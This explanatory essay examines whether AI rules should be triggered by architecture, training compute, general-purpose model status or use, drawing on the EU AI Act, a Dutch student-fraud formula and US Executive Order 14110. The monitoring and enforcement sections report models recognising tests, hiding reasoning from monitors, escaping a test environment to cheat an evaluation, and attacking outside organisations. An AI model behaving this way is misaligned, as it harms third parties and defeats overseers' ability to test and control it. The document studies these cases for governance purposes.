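# Should AI Rules Target Model Architecture, Training or Deployment Context?

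## What an AI rule can attach to

An AI regulation is a binding rule about how companies and public bodies build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Every rule needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a model, system, use or company under it. Some rules apply to a particular technique, some to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, some to particular uses such as hiring, and some to companies above a certain size.

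The term "artificial intelligence" is a poor basis for deciding what a rule covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) compares existing definitions of the term with the requirements for legal definitions in EU and US law, and finds the definitions much too broad and too vague. They cover both game-playing programs and software that diagnoses eye disease. Schuett recommends starting from the risk and defining the rule by how engineers made a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats a version of that choice, between rules for models and rules for uses, as central to the debate about the most advanced AI. Following that debate requires knowing what an AI product consists of and who makes each part.

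### From architecture to deployer

Today's AI products start with an architecture, the design of the network that does the computing. The network has layers of simple units, each passing numbers to the next layer. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. A transformer does nothing useful until it is trained, and two companies can start with the same design and end up with very different products.

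Training turns the design into a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, describes the process. In the first and largest run, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model's training task can be as simple as filling in missing words. When the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the total number of arithmetic operations the training compute and count it in FLOP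 (floating-point operations).

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. Developers may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Both methods change the model's weights. Copies with the same weights are the same model, wherever they run.

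Before anyone can use a model, someone has to build an AI system around it, with instructions, tools, filters and an interface. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. An agent is a system whose added software lets the model plan, remember and act, for instance by operating a computer. Whoever runs the system can also increase its inference compute, the computation a trained model uses each time it answers, which often lets the same weights solve harder problems.

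The developer (in EU law, the provider) is the company that builds a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer is whoever uses the system in their own work or service. The two are often different firms, as when one company's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not obvious. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model". They propose defining the model as the weights plus the architecture, including small trained add-ons that adjust the weights. A deployer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and any database the model consults belong to the system. Filters are harder to classify because some contain trained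 weights of their own. Companies' usage does not settle the matter, since OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4.

The line between a model and the rest of a system can matter a great deal in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model, and the defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. The court looked at what the developers had added: changed system prompts, the configuration of the safety constraints and the design of the conversations. In the United States, a settlement with the facial-recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faceprints but not its recognition algorithm, which Clearview could go on selling. Sun and colleagues observe that regulators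 in Europe, Canada and Australia did not separate the database from the algorithm in this way.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems based on their risks and for general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

### Trigger, addressee and duty

The common position "regulate the use, not the model" combines three questions into one: what triggers the rule, who must act once it applies, and what they must do.

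What triggers a rule and who must comply with it can vary independently. A law could apply to every model above a certain level of training compute but require hospitals using such a model to record its mistakes. Another could apply only to hiring tools but place its duties on the company that trained the underlying model. Actual bills show some of this variety. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models based on their training compute and required developers to submit safety plans. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, covered systems whose decisions could affect a person's access to services or opportunities such as banking, healthcare or a job. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users.

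Schuett uses the legal terms for the first two questions, material scope (what a law regulates) and personal scope (whom it regulates), and sets the second aside as hard enough to deserve its own paper. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely leave open the third question, what the law demands, because their paper is mainly about the trigger. They would use a company's spending on AI research as the trigger, but they also describe a mixed design in which a powerful model triggers duties that cover everything risky its developer does. Those duties could include guarding algorithmic secrets and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems, neither of which is a property of any model. A critic who thinks training compute is a bad trigger may therefore still accept the duties that follow from it, and finding a better trigger won't lighten those duties for someone who thinks they are too heavy.

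### Four tests for a trigger

Legislators often have to trigger a rule with a proxy, a feature that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger, because they cannot use the danger itself. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is over-inclusive because it prohibits a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty, dry road, where the risk is slight. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a driver to do 45 past a school in fog. Lowering the limit to 40 would cover that driver, but also many more harmless ones. Changing the limit reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better proxy reduces both.

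Speed limits are a practical proxy for dangerous driving because both drivers and police can measure speed. Many countries also have a separate offence of dangerous driving to cover cases that the limit misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in AI rules too, arguing that the law uses them routinely and that only bad ones are objectionable. Four tests help distinguish good proxies from bad ones. They draw on Schuett's requirements for legal definitions and on the practical considerations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advises lawmakers on the most capable models.

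A rule's trigger may not track the risk it is meant to address. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk it poses. Each step adds error, and definitions that rely on several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Companies can also widen the gap deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can also produce commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks, but the law's definition did not cover them.

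A trigger also has to be something that people outside the company can check. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and any competent laboratory can test a toy. Few facts about AI are as easy to check. Outsiders may need access to a data centre's records to confirm training compute, and they may have no way to see how much data a developer used. Relying on the company's own judgment is risky. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a New York AI rule that let each company decide whether it was in scope, and research that found widespread "null compliance".

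A duty cannot sensibly come before the fact that triggers it, so the choice of trigger limits when a rule can apply. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but it can measure what the model does only once the model exists, and it learns how many people depend on the model only after release. If a developer discovers after launch that a law covers its model, it is too late to require more careful handling of the training data.

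Finally, triggers become outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself lost its meaning, and the Institute for Law & AI judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Another change to the threshold would not have fixed this, which is why the California report recommends that legislators provide for changing the metric as well as the threshold. Even a simple update can be slow, because a US agency that follows the normal procedure for amending a rule needs anywhere from several months to several years.

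A trigger that does well on one test often does badly on another. One that referred directly to risk would pass the first test by definition, but the Institute for Law & AI considers risk even harder to measure than capability. Compute is easy to measure but is two steps removed from the harm. How much weight each test deserves depends on the rule's purpose. The number of employees is a reasonable trigger for a law meant to spare start-ups, but not for a law against cyberattacks.

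### One model, four deployers

Suppose a developer trains one model and sells access to it over the internet. Four customers build systems on it without changing its weights.

| Deployer | What it adds to the model | Who feels the effects |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A firm that screens job applicants | Instructions to score CVs against a job description | Applicants, who may never see the system |
| (b) A hospital that sorts emergency patients | Patient records, nurses' notes and instructions to rank by urgency | Patients, through the staff who read the ranking |
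| (c) A companion chatbot open to teenagers | A friendly persona and a memory of past conversations | The users themselves |
| (d) A software company with an AI agent | Tools to run code and reach the internet | The company, its customers and strangers online |

The possible harms fall into four kinds. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to harm others, for example by committing fraud or breaking into computers. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The agent in case (d) has the most obvious tools for such work, but a determined user might also try to coax attack code out of the companion chatbot, since both run on the same model.

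The main worries for the recruiter and the hospital are error and discrimination. A model may invent a qualification or overlook a symptom, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. The model may also rank one group below another for no good reason. Schuett notes that systems can reproduce the biases in their training data, and lists employee selection among the settings where developers have used them.

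A product can harm its user while working as its maker intended. For example, a chatbot can hold a lonely fourteen-year-old's attention for five hours a day without malfunctioning. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social contact.

Loss of control means that a system acts outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. A lesser version could happen in case (d), where an agent could delete a customer's files before any employee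 notices.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this variety that the model is usually the wrong thing to regulate. They argue that its many uses share only technical properties, such as size and training compute, and that rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Ball and Ramakrishnan see a danger in leaving the model unregulated. A tendency to deceive, for example, would enter the weights during training and reach every customer, and neither the recruiter nor the hospital would be likely to detect it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first best fits discrimination in hiring and the second best fits loss of control. A legislator still has to write one set of rules for all four deployers, and must decide what those rules should depend on when the architecture and weights are the same in every case.

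## Rules defined by technique or architecture

The oldest way to define AI in law is by how engineers build it. The European Commission took this approach when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposed definition, quoted in Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), covered software that pursued goals set by people, produced outputs such as predictions or decisions, and used at least one technique listed in an annex headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*. The annex included machine learning, in which a program learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. It also listed statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

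Scalzo, presenting the proposal for the Commission, said the definition should be neutral enough to cover techniques not yet developed, while the list would provide legal certainty. According to the text of the proposal on EU Monitor, the Commission could have updated the list by delegated acts, which are secondary rules that do not need a full new law. A more immediate problem than keeping the list current was that the definition, read literally, covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales, because it uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction.

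### From a list to a functional definition

The Council, which represents national governments, responded in December 2022 by narrowing the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Commission's *Council of EU* notice explains that the Council wanted to separate AI from simpler software. The European Parliament preferred a definition that didn't mention techniques. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* quotes a March 2023 draft that described only what a system does, and in May two parliamentary committees endorsed a technology-neutral definition meant to fit future systems as well.

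Party politics also influenced the definition. According to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, the narrower wording suited conservative groups, while left-of-centre politicians had pushed for a broader one. Legislators also moved the definition from the annex into its own article, which prevented the Commission from changing it later. This gave legislators control over the law's scope but made the definition harder to correct quickly.

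The final wording closely follows the revised definition that members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, approved in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or new content. It may or may not keep learning after release. Almost all software runs on a machine and produces outputs, so the definition relies mainly on the word "infers" to exclude software that is not AI.

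The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), released in February and formally adopted in July, show how hard it is to interpret "inference" without going back to techniques. The Commission writes that the requirement of autonomy does not refer to any particular technique or model architecture. To explain inference, however, it relies on the Act's recitals, which name machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. The Council had kept the same two groups in 2022, so the list of techniques became shorter and less prominent but never quite disappeared.

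The Commission excludes four kinds of software: basic data processing, such as searching a database; programs based on fixed rules of thumb; programs that make very simple predictions; and systems that only speed up or approximate established mathematical methods. Its examples of included and excluded systems use similar techniques.

| How the system works | Inside the definition | Outside the definition |
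|---|---|---|
| People write the rules | An early expert system for medical diagnosis | A chess program that scores positions by preset rules |
| It predicts from past data | Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions | A forecast that always gives the historical average share price |
| It uses machine learning | A robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error | A model that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation |

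In its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, and it excludes some systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), called part of the Commission's reasoning "bizarre" and argued that the length of use should be irrelevant. That seems right, because a method's age does not affect the harm it can do. ICCL also argued that logistic regression, a standard formula for combining weighted factors into a probability, is outside the law only when it helps with optimisation. On this reading, an agency that used it to decide who receives welfare benefits would still be using an AI system. The sentences that ICCL objected to in February were still in the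 version adopted in July. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Wrongly excluding a system from the Act's definition of AI can do more harm than wrongly including one. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, since most duties depend on further conditions, such as a high-risk use. Counting a harmless spreadsheet as AI would therefore place very little burden on its owner. But a harmful program that falls outside the definition is exempt from all the Act's rules for AI systems, whatever people use it for.

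### A formula with three factors

Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a scoring formula to look for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. The difference is now €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula used only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher risk scores. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way.

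The three factors did not include ethnicity, but together they singled out students with a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues used a program to sort the records of nearly 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019 into groups, without any data on the students' origins. The group with the most biased scores contained more vocational students and more who lived close to their parents. This matched national statistics on which students the formula had disadvantaged.

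DUO selected almost 25,000 students for home visits, and about 10,000 had to pay a fine, return grant money or both, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). In this letter to parliament, the education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable. She offered €2,000 plus interest to each penalised student and €500 to those who had only received a visit. She expected the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration.

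The formula was only one cause. Erasmus Magazine reports that the discrimination grew worse at every later stage and that DUO sometimes acted on flimsy evidence from the visits. A fairer formula would have sent inspectors to different addresses, but it would not have improved how they carried out the visits.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a formula like this one. Holstege and colleagues write that the Act prohibits this type of risk profiling. But the Act's definition of AI is not supposed to cover systems that run solely on rules written by people, and an agency whose staff had picked the factors and set the scores by hand could argue that it had never used AI. That argument would be much weaker if the agency had trained a model on past fraud cases and arrived at the same scores, although inspectors would have visited the same students. Letschert's letter establishes liability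 without needing the AI Act, through the ban on discrimination, data-protection law and the right to privacy, which apply however an agency produces its scores.

Architecture is just as poor a guide when the technology is advanced. Transformers transcribe speech, model proteins and run agents that write and execute code. A rule for transformers would cover all of these but not DUO. It would also give developers a reason to switch to another design, even if the resulting product were similar. According to Wang and colleagues, models are general-purpose because they learn by filling in missing parts of their own training data, which prepares them for many tasks that nobody specified in advance. They regard transformers and billions of parameters (roughly, weights) as the current way to build such models, not as a defining feature. US Executive Order 14110 nevertheless put a parameter count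 into one of its definitions.

### Predictive and generative AI

The best argument for technical distinctions in law is that legislators who ignore them write duties that companies cannot carry out. New Mexico's HB 60, an example from Wang and colleagues, covered systems that generate content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. A bank can list the factors in a credit-scoring model, such as income and missed payments, but the developer of a chatbot trained on trillions of pieces of text has no comparable list. New York's A6453-B defines AI in terms of predictions and decisions, yet its provisions on the theft of model weights are clearly meant for generative systems.

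Wang and colleagues contrast task-specific AI, trained to predict a particular outcome, with general-purpose AI. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2025, they called the two "predictive" and "generative". They identify four differences that matter for regulation, and the first is the range of uses. Task-specific tools mostly support decisions about people. Software for hiring, lending and tenant screening therefore raises similar questions about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can cover much of this software. General-purpose models can do these jobs too, but they also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise quite different concerns.

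Testing is also harder for general-purpose models. The developer of a task-specific model can set aside data with known outcomes and count how often the model predicts them correctly, and an outside auditor can repeat the count. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so its developers use collections of sample questions. The results may be of little use in predicting how the model will perform once a customer has fine-tuned it or written new instructions.

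General-purpose models also raise legal problems that rarely arose with older systems. A model that generates text and images can reproduce a copyrighted work, defame someone or help with the design of a biological weapon. Each of these problems already has its own body of law and experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI law could replace them. Finally, the developer of a task-specific tool usually knows what the customer wants it for and often builds it with them, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses.

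These differences justify varying the duties, but they are a weak reason to make "generative" the trigger. A recruiter can score CVs with a purpose-built model or a chatbot, and an applicant rejected because of ethnicity has the same complaint either way. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators start from how a system is used and the consequences of that use. They would accept a technical trigger only if rules about use cannot deal with the risk, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. They cite nuclear safety as a precedent, because regulators there cannot wait for a meltdown before they act.

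Even the exceptions they allow give little support to rules based on architecture. They suggest, for example, that a law could require image generators to include filters against fake sexual images of real people. Such a law would cover products based on what they do, and only the requirement to add a filter would be technical. Bans on facial recognition, which they also discuss, apply to software that identifies faces, whatever kind of network it uses.

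### Reasoning that people can read

Some design choices affect how well people can supervise a system. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent is about to delete a customer's files, a person or a second program reading those steps may be able to stop it. The steps can also show testers that a model is treating the situation as a possible test.

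*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for preserving the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper. Part of the argument rests on architecture. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so a long enough calculation has to go through the written steps. A model with a different design could feed its internal numbers back into itself and reason at length without writing anything down. Training can also make monitoring less reliable. If developers reward only correct final answers, the written steps may drift into a shorthand that people cannot follow, and if they penalise steps that look bad, the model may learn to leave those out. The paper acknowledges that monitoring already misses some misbehaviour, and asks developers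 to consider the effect on monitoring when they decide how to build and train a model.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how it could become harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, argues that the quality of this oversight will determine how far people can trust systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

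The AI Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether people can read a model's reasoning, and neither did California's vetoed SB 1047, which used training compute. Readable reasoning would be a more relevant trigger for rules than the use of a transformer, because it affects whether anyone notices a failure in time, but it would be difficult to apply. Regulators can see whether a model writes out its steps, but would find it much harder to establish that those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Models with the same architecture may also differ in this respect after training. If a law placed extra duties on models without readable reasoning, developers could avoid them by training models to produce plausible text that reveals little.

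Readable reasoning would work better as the subject of a duty on developers that a law already covers for some other reason. The law could require them to tell the regulator when a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and to explain what will replace the lost monitoring. Architecture would then affect what a company's safety plan contains, but not whether the company needs one.

In a definition of AI, techniques are most useful as examples. They help a company see quickly that its spam filter counts as AI and its database search does not. But a system's technique doesn't show whether it harms people, and a definition that depends on technique may exclude the simplest harmful systems. A law on welfare-fraud checks, for instance, would do better to cover any score an agency uses to choose whom to investigate, including one calculated with a formula that an official wrote by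 hand.

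## Foundation models and general-purpose models as legal categories

Legislators can also write rules for a class of models defined by the range of tasks they can perform. Such a rule can cover models with different architectures, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to another technique. The classes in use today go back to the term "foundation model", which researchers coined in 2021.

### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

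*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), written by more than 100 researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The researchers considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it.

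The Commission had proposed the AI Act four months earlier, and the proposal had no category for these models. It classified products by intended purpose, meaning the use a provider specifies, but a language model has no single purpose. A small firm that turned one into a hiring tool would have had to meet the rules for hiring tools, even though only the model's developer had much of the information needed to comply.

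The Council added "general purpose AI systems" to its version in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted the Stanford term, with a similar definition. Its version would have required providers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models, regardless of how customers used the models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December compromise kept binding duties but made them light for most models and heavier for the most capable. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", close to the name the Stanford group had rejected. The new definition put more weight on what a model can already do and less on how people adapt it.

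### The conditions in Article 3(63)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the definition in Article 3(63) of the Act gives companies no specific criteria to check themselves against. The definition has three conditions and an exclusion.

To qualify as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality". The Act does not specify how to measure generality, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) states that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision, which means learning to fill in missing parts of the data. Article 3(63) mentions self-supervision only as an example, so a model trained another way can also qualify.

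The model must also be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A small model that writes nonsense on every subject is general but not competent, while a chess program is competent at only one thing. The word "distinct" is harder to define, since translating from French and from German could count as one task or two. The European Commission considers it not feasible to list the tasks that a model must be able to perform.

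The model must be able to go into a variety of downstream systems, meaning products that other companies build on it. This condition excludes very little, since even a chess program could run inside dozens of apps. It mainly reflects why legislators cared about these models. It doesn't matter whether the developer releases the model as a download, as a physical copy or through access over the internet.

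Finally, the definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include a model that a company keeps to itself if its internal use is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own general-purpose model to decide on loans would therefore be covered, but a laboratory that used its newest model only for further research might not be.

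### The 10^23 test

The European Commission based its test on training compute and type of output because it could not list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both. According to the guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, which matches the recital.

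The guidelines include language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of content.

The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Several of the Commission's reference examples fell below the final threshold, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided that these models were not representative of those the Act should cover, and raised the threshold. Its explanation is based on who trained the models rather than what they could do, but the higher threshold also benefits a company that trains a similar model for sale, unless its model turns out to be unusually general.

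The test is only indicative, and the Commission's own examples show how a model can pass it and still fall outside the category.

| Model | Training compute | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates text | No, if it only transcribes |
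| Makes songs from written prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates sung words | No, if it only makes music |
| Models the weather | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

The transcription and music models used ten times the compute the test requires, and both produce language. They fall outside the category because they perform a narrow range of tasks. The compute figure was supposed to make that range easier to judge. The Commission also describes a sound-effects model whose speech does not stay coherent over a short conversation. This example suggests how the Commission understands competence, but it sets no minimum standard.

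The test is still useful for most companies. A start-up that spends a few thousand euros on training can tell that it is far below the threshold, and the developer of a leading chatbot knows it is far above. Only companies near the threshold, or with an unusually specialised large model, need to argue about whether their model is general-purpose. The Commission describes compute as an "imperfect proxy" and says it may use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in future.

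### What Article 53 requires

The general-purpose category brings four main duties, none of which depends on what customers do with the model.

| Duty under Article 53 | Whom it serves | Lifted for open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including on training, testing and energy use | Regulators, on request | Yes |
| Document the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build systems on it | Yes |
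| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Authors and other rights holders | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | The public, including rights holders | No |

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The Act sets stricter rules for the most capable models, which it classifies as general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They cannot use the open-source exemption.

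To use the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require a company to ask for permission once it exceeds a certain number of users. The developer also cannot make money from access, for example by showing advertisements on the only website that hosts the model. The developer may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. Exempt developers still have copyright duties because published weights reveal little about the works used in training.

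### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Only the Commission can enforce the duties, through its AI Office. Its powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

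The maximum fine for any breach of the rules for these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test models itself, and procedural rules adopted on 20 July provide for access through a model's programming interface, according to the law firm Sorainen. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases.

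The office has few people for this work. It has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

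The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Leading developers had to say how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training content.

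Two incidents that summer gave the office a harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

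Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. They are in doubt because both happened during tests. Besides the exclusion in Article 3(63), the Act exempts testing and development before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of that term describes a planned trial rather than an escape.

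The Commission can also point to its guidelines, which treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks throughout that lifecycle, so a company testing a new version of a model it already sold would struggle to describe the test as research on an unreleased product. Its defence would be stronger if the model were entirely new, although the organisations under attack would be no better off.

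Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. Several civil-society groups and researchers note in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself.

### The American "dual-use foundation model"

In the United States, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a different approach and put danger into the definition itself. A "dual-use foundation model" had to meet five conditions:

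- its developer trained it on broad data;
- the training generally used self-supervision;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people could apply it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model with safety filters still fell into the category, which made sense because filters can fail and someone who has the weights can remove them.

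Only the last condition concerns danger. Because a model had to meet all five, the other four could only exclude dangerous models. If a developer compressed a model that was very good at breaking into computers down to eight billion parameters, the smaller version would fall outside the definition even if it had kept that skill.

The condition about danger was relevant, but companies had to report their training plans before there was a model to test. The order therefore set reporting thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote more precise conditions. These thresholds covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

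The biological threshold fits poorly with the rest of the definition. A model trained mainly on DNA has not learned from broad data in the usual sense, and few people outside biology would use it. The order covered such models at a thousandth of the general threshold because of the particular harm they might make possible rather than their generality.

The duties were modest. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could revoke it on his own authority, whereas repealing the EU's category would take a new law.

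### Generality, danger and information

Generality explains why one model, and any flaw in it, can reach all four deployers in the earlier example, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous any of the four is. Article 53 applies the same basic duties to a modest image generator and to a model that can break into another company's servers. The Act relies on its systemic-risk category to distinguish them. Conversely, a model that designs only viruses may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, in which case none of the model rules would apply to it.

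Defenders of the category can reply that it was never meant to measure danger. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that companies building on a general-purpose model need to understand its capabilities and limitations to use it well and to meet their own obligations. The recruiter cannot work out from a chat window what kinds of data the model was trained on, but the developer can document this once for thousands of customers. The AI Office has also opened a channel for these customers to report developers that break the rules.

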